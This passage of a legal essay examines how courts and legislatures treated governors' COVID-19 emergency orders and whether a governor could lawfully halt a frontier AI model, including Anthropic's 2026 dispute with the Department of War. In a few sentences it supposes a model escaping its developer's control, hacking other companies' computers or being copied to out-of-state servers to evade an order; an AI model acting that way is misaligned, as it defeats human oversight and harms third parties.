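Six weeks later, the Kentucky Supreme Court reached the opposite result and upheld Governor Andy Beshear's orders, which a speedway, a bakery and a child-care center had challenged with the support of the state's attorney general. The court rejected the nondelegation argument even though Kentucky's constitution separates the branches of government more strictly than most. It unanimously concluded that expecting the state's part-time legislature to lead the response to an emergency would be "impractical, if not impossible" (quoted in Schwab). The legislature's regular sessions cannot exceed 60 working days in even-numbered years and 30 in odd-numbered ones, and only the governor can call a special session. The court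 also found enough guidance in the statute's definitions and procedures.

Whether the legislature could meet mattered in Kentucky but doesn't explain the other results. Legislatures in Pennsylvania, Massachusetts and California meet for much of the year, as Michigan's does, yet the governors of those three states won and Michigan's lost.

The Massachusetts justices knew about the Michigan ruling. The New Civil Liberties Alliance (2020), a law firm that represented the challengers in *Desrosiers*, sent it to them after oral argument. The justices upheld Baker's orders two months later, finding that the legislature had set the policy in the Civil Defense Act and that Baker was carrying it out.

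In Pennsylvania, a group of Republican state senators made a nondelegation argument in *Wolf v. Scarnati*, decided in July 2020. The court rejected it, partly because the legislature had made what Schwab calls the "basic policy choices" in the emergency statute. The court also held that a legislative resolution to end an emergency had to go to the governor, who could veto it. This made this legislative power weaker than it had seemed in *DeVito*, where the justices had described it as a counterweight to the governor's powers.

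California's decisions are the most important of these for AI companies. *Newsom v. Superior Court* arose from a lawsuit by two Republican members of the state Assembly, James Gallagher and Kevin Kiley, over an order that changed voting procedures for the November 2020 election. A trial judge in Sutter County agreed with them and also barred Governor Gavin Newsom from issuing any order under the Emergency Services Act that made new law or changed existing law.

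The Court of Appeal threw out that injunction. California's courts allow the legislature to delegate power if it decides the fundamental policy itself and gives adequate direction for carrying it out. The judges thought the Act did both, because the legislature had decided that the state should act to reduce harm from emergencies and had limited the governor's powers to that purpose. They also relied on the Act's safeguards, such as the legislature's power to end an emergency.

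In *Ghost Golf*, a different group of appeal judges followed the earlier decision in a case about businesses. They rejected the nondelegation argument against the color-coded system that Newsom's administration had used to decide what could open in each county.

California's Act might not have survived in Michigan, since it is about as broad and open-ended as Michigan's 1945 act. The main difference is that California's legislature can end an emergency without the governor's agreement. That is a meaningful safeguard, but the Michigan court's majority also cared about precise standards, and California's are not much more precise. The California Supreme Court has not decided whether the Act delegates too much power, and the appeal courts' rulings do not bind it. It could decide the question if a frontier developer with billions of dollars at stake challenged a halt order.

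### Could a governor declare the same emergency again?

Whitmer lost by a wider margin under Michigan's 1976 act, which ended an emergency after 28 days unless both houses of the legislature approved an extension. In early April 2020 she asked for 70 more days, but legislators extended the emergency only through April 30. That day she signed an order ending it, then immediately signed another declaring it again for the same reason.

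Whitmer's lawyers pointed out that under the act the governor "shall" declare an emergency whenever one exists. They argued that she therefore had to declare another one, because the virus was still spreading. All seven justices rejected this, reasoning that the 28-day limit would mean nothing if a governor could restart it at will. They also rejected the argument that the limit was an improper legislative veto, since the legislature had granted power for a fixed time and declined to extend it, without canceling anything Whitmer had done.

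A similar dispute in Wisconsin was closer. The state's emergency statute limits a declaration to 60 days unless the legislature extends it. Governor Tony Evers first declared a COVID-19 emergency in March 2020, then issued a series of new declarations from July onward and used them to require masks. In February 2021 legislators voted to end the emergency then in effect, and Evers declared another the same day. Jeré Fabick, a Wisconsin taxpayer, asked the state's Supreme Court to stop the repeated declarations.

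Justice Brian Hagedorn wrote for the 4–3 majority that Evers needed the legislature's approval for the new declarations because they arose from the same underlying condition as the first.

Justice Ann Walsh Bradley's dissent argued that the statute set no limit on the number of emergencies a governor could declare. Infections had fallen and surged again, hospitals had come under new strain, and Evers had based each declaration on the conditions at the time. Bradley thought a governor should be able to respond to a new wave of infections just as he could to a second flood on the same river. The comparison is somewhat persuasive for a virus that comes and goes, but it would work less well for a halt order against a single AI model, because the danger would probably be the same on day 61 as on day 1.

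Both rulings depended on a deadline in the statute. Oregon's relevant emergency statute had no such deadline, and opponents of Governor Kate Brown's orders argued that a 28-day limit in the state's separate public-health emergency law applied. The Oregon Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Elkhorn Baptist Church v. Brown* (2020). California's Act also has no deadline for statewide civilian emergencies, so a similar challenge there would have little legal basis.

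Deadlines and lawsuits also do little to limit a governor in the first days of an emergency. The court decided *DeVito* unusually quickly, but still took 25 days after the closure order. Michigan's ruling came more than six months after Whitmer first banned medical procedures. In Wisconsin, Evers made repeated declarations for eight months before he lost in court. None of the eight rulings stopped an order within its first three weeks, so even the governors who eventually lost had been able to act when the danger seemed most urgent. A large AI company might do better than a salon owner, since its experienced lawyers could ask a judge for an injunction the same afternoon an order was issued.

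### Did it matter who signed the order?

In Wisconsin, Governor Evers's first emergency declaration could last only 60 days, but the state's disease-control law had no such limit. It let the Department of Health Services close schools, ban public gatherings and take "all emergency measures necessary" against communicable disease. In April 2020 Evers told Andrea Palm, who ran the department, to use that law. Palm's Emergency Order 28 extended the stay-at-home requirement and kept non-essential businesses closed, and the Republican legislature sued.

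The Wisconsin Supreme Court struck down almost all of the order by a 4–3 vote. The majority stressed that the case was about the powers of Palm, an unelected official, not the governor's emergency powers.

The majority held that Palm's order was legally a rule because it applied to everyone in the state and anyone who might enter it. Wisconsin agencies must follow a set procedure to make a rule, which gives legislators a chance to review it, and Palm had not followed that procedure. The majority also held that the order went beyond the disease-control law because it confined people who had no known exposure to the virus and banned most travel. Postell describes this as a milder use of the nondelegation principle. Two justices in the majority would have gone further, but the court left the statute in place and declined to read its vague words broadly, because a broad reading might have made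 the law unconstitutional.

The dissents are persuasive on both points. Justice Rebecca Dallet argued that "all emergency measures necessary" should be read plainly, and that even the state's expedited procedure for emergency rules takes weeks, during which a disease spreads. Hagedorn, a conservative who later wrote the decision against Evers in *Fabick*, also dissented. He thought that a temporary response to a particular outbreak was not a rule, and that legislators who regretted giving the department such broad power could change the law.

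Challengers in other states had less success with the argument about procedure. Kentucky's Supreme Court held that Beshear did not have to use the state's process for making regulations. In Alabama, a county judge dismissed *Munza v. Ivey*, which claimed that the state had required masks without the notice and review its procedure law demanded, according to Ballotpedia's *Lawsuits about state actions and policies in response to the coronavirus*.

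A governor could avoid the problem in Palm by personally signing the halt order under the emergency statute. The order could also name one company or one building, which would make it hard to describe as a rule for the general public.

Hagedorn's votes also suggest that judges did not simply follow their parties. The Michigan court divided along party lines, with justices nominated by Republicans ruling against a Democratic governor. But Kentucky's court ruled unanimously for a Democratic governor who faced a Republican legislature and attorney general. The Massachusetts court also ruled unanimously for its governor, Baker, although he had appointed most of the justices. Politics probably influenced some of the close cases, but the wording of the statutes mattered too. In Michigan, Whitmer lost unanimously under the law with a clear deadline, but by only one vote under the law without one.

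Michigan's ruling ended Whitmer's orders, but restrictions continued under the state's public-health code, which the ruling left in place. According to ICLE (2020), a Michigan legal-education institute, the ruling had no immediate legal effect because the court was only answering a federal judge's questions. The justices made it effective later that month through their order in the legislature's own case. By then the state's health department had used the code to issue new limits on gatherings and a mask requirement, and in November it closed indoor restaurant dining and movie theaters across the state. A governor who lost a case over an AI halt order could not fall back on those disease-control powers.

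## What rights did closed businesses assert, and what could an AI company add?

Closed businesses also claimed that the 2020 orders violated their constitutional rights by depriving them of liberty and property, favoring their competitors and leaving them to bear the cost. They lost most of these cases, while churches, which had a stronger right to rely on, won several. A frontier AI developer could make the same arguments and add free speech claims, which few shops could make.

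The outcome often depended on how much justification a court demanded. Courts demand very little when a state regulates business, but they apply strict scrutiny when it restricts worship, or speech because of its content. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that it has a compelling reason and that a less restrictive rule would not work.

### Due process and equal protection

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deprive any person of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law" or to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". Both clauses protect companies as well as people. Courts read the due process clause as requiring fair procedures and, under a doctrine called substantive due process, as barring some unreasonable laws even when officials apply them fairly.

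Businesses could once use the Due Process Clause to overturn economic regulations. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), decided the same year as *Jacobson*, the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. The Court abandoned that approach in the 1930s. It now applies rational-basis review to economic rules, under which a rule survives if it has some rational connection to a legitimate purpose. The state needs no evidence for the connection, and the purpose can be one its lawyers thought of afterward. Challengers have to rule out every conceivable justification. A state may also address one part of a problem and leave the rest for later, so showing that a similar business stayed open is rarely enough.

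A case about Michigan's gyms shows how low this standard is. In June 2020 a federal judge blocked Governor Gretchen Whitmer's order keeping indoor gyms closed, because the state had offered little explanation for treating them differently from other businesses. The federal appeals court put that ruling on hold within days. It considered it enough that people breathing hard in an enclosed space might plausibly spread the virus.

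The best-known victory for businesses came in *County of Butler v. Wolf*. In May 2020 four counties in western Pennsylvania, a congressman, three state legislators and several small businesses sued Governor Tom Wolf and the state's health secretary. The businesses included hair salons, drive-in theaters and a farm. Judge William Stickman heard testimony about how the governor's office had chosen which businesses were "life sustaining", and ruled against the state on September 14.

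The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania held that the business closures violated both due process and equal protection. It also struck down the stay-at-home order and the limits on gatherings. In his due process ruling, Judge Stickman relied on a citizen's right "to support himself by pursuing a chosen occupation", a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Court Holds Pennsylvania's Shutdown Order Unconstitutional*. He wrote that an economy is "not a machine that can be shut down and restarted at will", a line the National Law Review reprinted. He was also struck that officials had never written down a definition of "life sustaining".

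The equal protection ruling depended on how the closures treated competing shops. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *County of Butler v. Wolf*, Judge Stickman was especially troubled that big-box stores could stay open while smaller shops selling similar products had to close. Closing a small furniture store sent its customers to a larger store with more people inside, which Stickman thought defeated the purpose of keeping people apart.

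That is a sensible criticism of the policy but doubtful as constitutional law. The state could have reasoned that big-box stores also sold food and medicine, and that one trip to a single store was safer than trips to several. Courts applying rational-basis review normally accept such a guess. The law firm Alston & Bird (2020) described the decision as a departure from the general trend in federal courts. Another firm, Reed Smith (2020), noted that a federal judge in the eastern half of the state had dismissed due process claims against some of the same orders two weeks earlier.

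Stickman's ruling had little practical effect. He declined to suspend it while the state appealed, but the appeals court suspended it on October 1. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained that the stay let Pennsylvania keep enforcing its limits on gatherings and, at least in theory, close businesses again.

By the time the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided *County of Butler v. Governor of Pennsylvania* (2021), the orders had expired, Pennsylvania's voters had amended the state constitution to limit the governor's emergency powers, and the legislature had ended the emergency. The three judges found nothing left to decide, so they dismissed the appeal and vacated Stickman's judgment, which erased it as a precedent, without saying whether he had been right. One of them, Judge Kent Jordan, wrote separately that whether the dispute was over was not an easy question, because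 Wolf's administration still maintained that the health secretary could close non-essential businesses.

A halt order would probably survive rational-basis review. A governor could cite test results, a security incident or expert warnings, and could halt only the largest developers at first. The order would be most vulnerable if it stopped one company's model while a rival kept selling an equally dangerous one, because customers would switch, as Pennsylvania's furniture buyers did.

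The end of *Butler* also matters for a short halt, because an order that lasted a month could expire before any appeals court ruled on it. Federal courts can still decide a dispute that was too brief to litigate, but only if the same party can reasonably expect the same treatment again. A developer might meet that condition more easily than Pennsylvania's hair salons could in 2021, because it would presumably go on building more capable models and the governor would still have the power to stop it.

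### Religion and the problem of exemptions

The Supreme Court initially ruled against churches, voting 5–4 in May 2020 to leave California's attendance limits for worship in place. Chief Justice John Roberts cited *Jacobson* and pointed out that the state had imposed similar or stricter limits on concerts, lectures and sports. In November, after Justice Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the Court voted 5–4 to block New York's limits of 10 or 25 worshippers in the worst-affected areas, where some shops faced no such caps.

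*Tandon v. Newsom* (April 2021) turned this into a general rule. California had limited gatherings in private homes to members of three households, and the challengers wanted to hold Bible studies and prayer meetings at home. The same limit applied to secular gatherings in homes, so it did not appear to single out religion, but the Court blocked it anyway, again by 5–4. The Court said in an unsigned opinion that strict scrutiny applies whenever a state treats *any* comparable secular activity better than religious exercise. Whether two activities are comparable depends on the risk they pose to the state's goal, not on why people gather. California let people from more than three households mix in hair salons, shops, movie theaters and indoor restaurants, and it had not shown that prayer at home was more dangerous.

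Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the right comparison was with secular gatherings in homes, which the state had treated the same way. People in a living room tend to stay longer and talk more than people in a shop, and homes are often smaller and less ventilated. The majority's approach makes it hard to write any emergency order with exceptions, since a challenger needs to find only one exempted activity that looks as risky as the restricted one.

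A frontier developer has no religious claim of its own. A church that relied on a halted data center to stream its services might have one if the order let secular customers with similar needs stay online, though this is unlikely. The more important lesson is that exemptions do little harm to an order under rational-basis review, and may even make it look more reasonable, but under strict scrutiny they are evidence that the state tolerates the same danger elsewhere. A governor could safely exempt servers that store hospital records, since those do not pose the danger that a training run does. An exemption for a university or a defense contractor training an equally capable model would be harder to defend if a court decided that the order restricted speech and applied strict scrutiny.

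### Compensation for lost business

The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the same rule binds the states. Seizing a building is the clearest kind of taking. A regulation can also count as a taking if it is severe enough, and closed businesses argued that the closure orders were.

Businesses that claimed the closures had taken their property without compensation faced two tests. The Supreme Court automatically treats a regulation as a taking if it permanently eliminates all of a property's economic value. For less severe rules, courts apply the test in *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the financial loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the nature of the government's action. Temporary measures usually fall under the second test. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council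 v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking, because the land would regain its value once the ban ended.

Courts used that precedent to reject most of the claims from 2020. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court relied on it in *DeVito*, the April 2020 decision that upheld Wolf's authority, and the New Mexico Supreme Court rejected business owners' claims for compensation in 2021. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against a Mississippi tanning salon. The salon had been closed for weeks, but it still had its building and equipment and could use them again. Judges also gave weight to the purpose of the orders, since states have long been able to stop a harmful use of property without paying the owner. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer received no compensation when the state banned making beer, although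 his brewery lost most of its value.

An older doctrine goes further and lets officials destroy property in an emergency. The R Street Institute's *Checks, Balances, and Emergencies* quotes the Supreme Court's explanation in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) that when fire threatened a whole community, the government could "with immunity" destroy a few people's property to save many others. In that case, the Court denied oil companies payment for terminals in Manila that the US Army had blown up before Japanese troops arrived. The doctrine's limits are unsettled. In 2024, Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Neil Gorsuch wrote that the Court had never decided how the Takings Clause applies when police destroy an innocent person's property.

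Some landlords did better than the closed businesses. Federal appeals courts allowed takings claims to proceed against Minnesota's eviction ban in 2022 and against the CDC's in 2024. These bans forced owners to let other people stay on their property, and courts treat that much more like a seizure than they do an order to close.

The distinction would affect an AI company's claim for payment after a halt order. If a governor told a data center's owner to switch off its servers, the owner's claim would be roughly like the tanning salon's. The owner's losses could be far larger, because AI chips are expensive and lose value quickly as better ones come out. Larger losses would help the owner under the *Penn Central* test, but they are seldom enough by themselves. The claim would be much stronger if the governor sent officers to occupy the building or took over the servers to run safety tests.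 In California, a statute requires the state to pay for property it commandeers.

An AI developer seeking billions of dollars from the state that stopped it would probably have to sue in that state's own courts, because states are generally immune from suits for money in federal court. A federal appeals court dismissed claims by Michigan bowling alleys and skating rinks for this reason in 2022.

### Stronger rights under state constitutions

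State constitutions can protect businesses more than the U.S. Constitution does. North Carolina's declares that people have a right to "the enjoyment of the fruits of their own labor", and the state's courts take these words seriously.

Ace Speedway, a stock-car track in Alamance County, reopened in May 2020 with a crowd of more than 2,000, although Governor Roy Cooper had limited outdoor gatherings to 25 people. One of its owners had publicly criticized the restrictions, and a sign at the track described a later race as a peaceful protest. The state's health secretary declared the speedway an imminent hazard, ordered it to close and took it to court. The speedway countersued, claiming that the state had violated its right to earn a living and had singled it out for speaking up while leaving alone other tracks that broke the same rule.

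The North Carolina Supreme Court unanimously let both claims proceed in *Kinsley v. Ace Speedway* (2024). Under the court's test, the state must have a proper purpose, and the means it chose must be reasonable in light of the burden on the business. The second requirement depends on evidence, so a judge can't dismiss a case just by imagining a reason for the order, as a federal court might. The justices held only that the speedway was entitled to try to prove the closure unlawful.

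Bar owners brought a similar challenge. Cooper had let restaurants that served alcohol reopen in May 2020 but kept many bars shut for months longer. A state appeals court ruled for a bar owners' association in April 2024, finding the different treatment illogical. In August 2025 the state Supreme Court allowed that lawsuit and a second one by individual bars to continue, so the state might have to pay damages.

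These cases are the most useful of the economic precedents for an AI company, but their reach is limited. North Carolina has large data centers, although the leading frontier developers have their headquarters elsewhere. Texas, another important state for data centers, also has a stricter test than the federal one. In *Patel v. Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation* (2015), the Texas Supreme Court struck down a requirement that eyebrow threaders complete 750 hours of training, reasoning that a rule with a legitimate purpose can still be so burdensome that it is oppressive. A governor in either state would need evidence ready when the company sued. California's courts have generally stayed closer to the federal approach.

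### Is training or running a model speech?

Few closed businesses could plausibly argue that an order restricted their speech. The campaign committee of Danny DeVito, a candidate in Pennsylvania, made this argument because the closure order covered its office. The state Supreme Court rejected it, reasoning that the order restricted the use of a place and that the candidate could still reach voters by phone and online. A company whose product writes text would have a stronger initial argument that a halt restricts speech.

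The strength of an AI company's free-speech claim depends on whether a halt order restricts speech or conduct. Courts have held since around 2000 that computer code can be speech, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. But code also makes machines do things, and the government has more freedom to regulate that function. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and must not restrict much more speech than necessary.

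A developer could argue that training a model creates an expressive work. Its staff choose the data and shape how the model responds, much as an editor shapes a newspaper. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expression. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority opinion, wondered in a concurrence whether those choices would still count as expression if a company left them to an AI.

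A governor would reply that training is an industrial process in which thousands of chips adjust billions of numbers, and nobody can read the result. *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) supports this view. New York officials wanted to close an adult bookstore for a year because customers were using it for prostitution, and the owners claimed this would violate their freedom of speech. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not apply, since the closure had nothing to do with the books. A governor who closed a data center because a model there had hacked into other companies' computers could make the same argument.

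Stopping a model that people already use raises a further issue because they lose answers they want to read. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the company invoke its users' rights but said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. The ruling settles little because it came early in the case and does not bind other courts.

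*TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025) offers a closer parallel to a halt order. Congress had passed a law that would effectively shut down TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the law restricted speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and unanimously upheld it. The justices accepted that Congress was worried about China collecting data on some 170 million American users, a concern that did not depend on what anyone said in the videos. So the government may close a major channel for speech, even one it singles out by name, for reasons unrelated to the content. But the Court gave substantial weight to Congress's judgment about a foreign adversary and stressed that its decision was narrow. A governor acting alone on a few days' evidence could not expect as much deference.

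If a court thought a halt order involved speech, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The result would then depend on the danger the governor identified. An order issued because a model was escaping its developer's control or attacking computer networks would address the model's actions. But if the model was giving users instructions for making a pathogen, the order would address the information itself, and the company could argue for strict scrutiny. A governor who halted a model because of its political answers would almost certainly lose.

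The order's form would also affect how easily the state could defend it. A pause in training is easier to defend than a ban on running a finished model, because the public has not yet received anything from a model still in training. Shutting down a data center is harder to defend if it also hosts news sites and other companies' services, because the order would then restrict much speech that posed no danger.

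### Retaliation

A company can also bring a speech claim without showing that its model's output is speech, by arguing that the government acted to punish what the company's leaders said. Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, made this argument in 2026.

The dispute began over a contract with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic did not allow the department to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans, but the department insisted on a right to "all lawful uses". On February 26 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly rejected that demand. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors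 from doing business with it.

In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Someone claiming retaliation must show that they engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can then defend itself by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

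Lin found plenty of evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the memorandum justifying the designation cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it had acted because of the contract terms, but Lin noted that the same restrictions had been in place for two years, during which officials praised Claude and gave the company a high-level security clearance. Officials kept negotiating after the designation and told Anthropic that a deal was very close, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

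A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion from much of the same history. Anthropic had filed two cases because only that court can review certain supply-chain designations, as Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explained. Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). But he found that the advocacy had not caused the designation. The department had awarded Anthropic a contract in 2025 despite years of such statements, and had continued negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. The department acted only when Anthropic rejected a term the department considered essential. One judge joined Katsas. The third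 thought the statute did not authorize the designation and did not rule on the speech claim.

Both rulings could still be reversed. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision. In the Washington case, Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear it. Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court's record made a rehearing likely.

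The Washington ruling would help a governor less than it helped Hegseth. Katsas reasoned that the First Amendment did not require the department to keep doing business with a company it distrusted, but a governor who ordered a halt would be regulating a company rather than refusing to buy from it. Lin drew this distinction and gave the government less leeway because its measures went well beyond ending a contract.

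Frontier developers and their executives often criticize state officials and lobby against AI laws, so most of them could point to some protected speech. They would find it harder to show that this speech led to the order if the governor had acted on a failed safety test or a break-in. A governor could also cite a developer's own published warnings about its model. Courts allow the government to use speech as evidence, and relying on a warning is different from punishing a company for giving it. Still, developers might publish less about their models' risks if they thought a governor would use that information to shut them down.

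### One company or a whole class?

Closure orders in 2020 applied to broad categories of business. A halt order naming a single developer would largely avoid the rulemaking objection that succeeded in Wisconsin, but it would give the company other grounds to challenge the order.

An AI company could assert a right to be heard. The Supreme Court held in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) that officials need not offer everyone a hearing when they adopt a rule that affects many people, since those people can protect themselves by voting. But when the government makes a decision about one company based on facts about that company, it must normally give the company notice and a chance to respond before acting.

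Lin ruled for Anthropic on this ground as well, and the facts show why a hearing can be useful. The government warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The company could have explained this beforehand if asked. A governor's staff, working quickly and with little technical expertise, could make a similar mistake.

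An emergency can justify acting before holding a hearing. Lin acknowledged this, giving the example of freezing a suspected terrorist group's assets before it can move them. A governor could make a similar argument about a developer that might copy its model to servers in another state if it had a day's warning. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors shut down a mine immediately if it threatened the public, because the owner could get a prompt hearing afterward. The governor would need to explain why this particular danger could not wait, not just refer to safety in general, and then hear the company's side within days. In *DeVito*, Pennsylvania's court accepted the waiver process as an adequate opportunity to object, even though it came after the closure.

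A named company could also bring a class-of-one claim, which requires showing that officials intentionally treated it differently from others in the same position without a rational reason. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court let a homeowner bring such a claim against a village that had demanded a much wider strip of land from her than from her neighbors in return for connecting her to the water supply. A governor could defeat the claim by pointing to a real difference, such as a dangerous capability that testers found only in that company's model.

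The Constitution also forbids states from passing bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named party without a trial. In 2002, a federal appeals court used this ban to strike down a New York law that made one power company, Consolidated Edison, bear the costs of an outage at its nuclear plant. The ban applies to legislation, and it is unclear whether it would cover a governor's order. A halt meant to prevent harm would not normally count as punishment, though an AI company could more easily argue that it was punishment if the governor announced it as a lesson to the industry.

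Ordering every frontier developer to stop would avoid most of these problems. The order would be hard to portray as revenge against one critic, and no company could complain that its rivals were still working. But the governor would have to justify stopping firms that had done nothing wrong, and the order would restrict more speech. SB 53's computing threshold would also cover so few companies that a judge might treat each as if the order had named it.

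Much could depend on what a judge did in the first few days. When Anthropic asked the Washington court to suspend its designation in April 2026, the judges refused. They contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with the danger of interfering in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin, however, had blocked the measures before her with a preliminary injunction. A governor could not cite a war and would get less deference, but could argue that a company can recover from a few lost weeks more easily than the public can recover from a catastrophe.

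## How did legislatures cut back emergency powers after 2020?

Legislatures took away far more of governors' emergency power than courts did. In 2021, lawmakers in 45 states proposed more than 300 measures to limit it, according to *The Lockdown Showdown*, an article in Reason, a libertarian magazine that supported the effort. Schwab counts sixteen states, with about 43% of the US population, where governors lost some power. Fifteen passed a law or amended their constitution, and in Michigan the state supreme court struck down the 1945 emergency act.

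In April 2020, 33 legislatures could already vote to end a governor's emergency declaration, according to Ballotpedia's *Eight states have enacted laws limiting governors' emergency powers*. But the emergency continued until they did, and in some states the governor could veto the vote. Under the typical reform, an emergency ends after a few weeks unless legislators vote to continue it, so the governor's opponents can end it by blocking that vote.

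### What the count includes

Other totals are higher because they measure different things. Schwab's figure of more than 750 bills covers both the 2020 and 2021 sessions. Kaiser Health News found that at least 26 states had put limits on public-health orders by September 2021, but Reason notes that this total included bans on private employers' mask and vaccine rules.

Schwab counts any state whose governor lost any emergency power, so the changes in the sixteen states vary widely. Utah required its governor to give notice before declaring an emergency, while Pennsylvania amended its constitution. In many of the sixteen, a governor can still close businesses for a few weeks.

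Schwab, relying on a 2023 survey, reports that Texas left restrictions on businesses entirely to the legislature, but this looks partly wrong. McGee's (2021) *Senate passes bill to curb Texas governor's power during emergency* reports that the state Senate passed a bill in April 2021 requiring the governor to call a special session for any emergency longer than 30 days, but the House still had to approve it. Four years later, another bill proposed to forbid executive orders that restricted business operations, according to Texas Policy Research's *HB 5464*. That bill would have been pointless if the law already forbade such orders. Its author was Shelley Luther, the salon owner jailed in 2020, who had since won a seat in the Texas House.

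In November 2026, after Democrats won every statewide office in Texas, Republican State Representative Brian Harrison asked Governor Greg Abbott to call a special session to restrict the governor's emergency powers before Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, takes office in January. Harrison said that Texas law gives a governor "effectively all the powers of a dictator" and that he had made the same demand when Abbott was re-elected four years earlier (Radcliffe, 2026, *GOP Lawmaker Seeks Limits on Texas Governor Before Hinojosa Takes Office*). Texas voters had already limited the governor's power over worship in 2021 by amending the state constitution to protect religious services from closure.

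New York's place on the list is debatable too, because its legislature mainly took back a temporary power it had granted in 2020. Texas and New York together have about 15% of the country's population, so the 43% figure depends heavily on whether they are counted.

The count also leaves out five states that belong in it. Arizona, Virginia and Wyoming passed limits that appear in Schwab's footnotes but not in the total. West Virginia set a 60-day limit in 2023, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Legislative Oversight of Emergency Executive Powers*. Iowa's governor signed new limits on June 2, 2026. ALEC, a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators, welcomed them as close to its own proposal. Together the five states have about 6% of the US population.

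Other attempts in 2026 did not become law. Delaware's governor vetoed a limit on emergency orders, according to Delaware Public Media's *Gov. Meyer vetoes limit to governor's emergency orders* (2026). A New York bill for a 45-day limit died in June, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. A California bill introduced in February would end any emergency after 90 days unless the legislature extended it. It would also forbid the governor to create or amend state law, a power that the state's appeal courts have twice upheld. The bill went to an Assembly committee, according to California Policy Center's *AB 1835*.

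### Deadlines and bans

The new laws limited governors in two ways. Structural limits shorten emergency declarations or require the legislature's consent to extend them, whatever the emergency. Substantive limits forbid particular acts, such as closing a business or a church, even on the first day of an emergency.

In the table below, "indirect" means a closure order based on the emergency statute ends when the governor's emergency authority expires. "Direct" means the law deals with closures specifically.

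| State | Main limit | Days | Reaches business closures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (2021) | Orders restricting people's movement expire | 10 | Indirect, through stay-at-home orders |
| Kansas (2021) | Legislature must agree to continue; a council of legislators can revoke orders | 15 | Direct, in a pandemic |
| Montana (2021) | Declaration expires | 21 | Indirect; a direct ban covers local governments |
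| Pennsylvania (2021) | Declaration expires | 21 | Indirect |
| Michigan (1976 act, still in force) | Declaration expires | 28 | Indirect |
| Arizona (2022) | Declaration expires; governor must brief legislators before renewing a public-health emergency | 30 | Indirect |
| Kentucky (2021) | Orders expire | 30 | Direct, if the business follows federal health guidance |
| New York (2021) | No new directives; old ones renewable | 30 per renewal | Direct, by removing the power used in 2020 |
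| Tennessee (2021) | Declaration expires, previously after 60 days | 45 | Indirect |
| Virginia (2022) | Orders expire; no similar order without the legislature | 45 | Indirect |
| Arkansas (2021) | Public-health emergency expires | 60 | Indirect |
| Idaho (2021) | Declaration expires; governor may not alter statutes | 60 | Indirect |
| West Virginia (2023) | Declaration expires; legislature can end it sooner | 60 | Indirect |
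| Ohio (2021) | Declaration expires; legislators can rescind orders | 90 | Reported as direct |

The details of Ohio's law are uncertain. Reason reports that it limits emergencies to 30 days and stops governors from closing businesses, but Schwab gives the limit as 90 days. The two figures probably describe different rules, since Ohio legislators can cancel an emergency after 30 days.

Direct bans on closing businesses are less common than deadlines. Kansas has the clearest ban, which the Republican legislature passed and Governor Laura Kelly, a Democrat, signed. Two public-health associations objected that the law would protect "super-spreader venues".

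States protected guns and worship more than ordinary commerce. Fourteen states passed laws to stop governors from changing firearm rules in an emergency, although according to Schwab no governor had tried to. Indiana barred its governor from restricting religious organizations more tightly than essential businesses. Voters in Texas and Louisiana added protections for worship to their state constitutions, with 62% and 79% in favor.

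A deadline would not stop a governor from closing businesses or ordering a halt to AI in the first weeks of an emergency, when the governor would most want to act. The details of the deadline matter more in a long emergency, as events in five states show.

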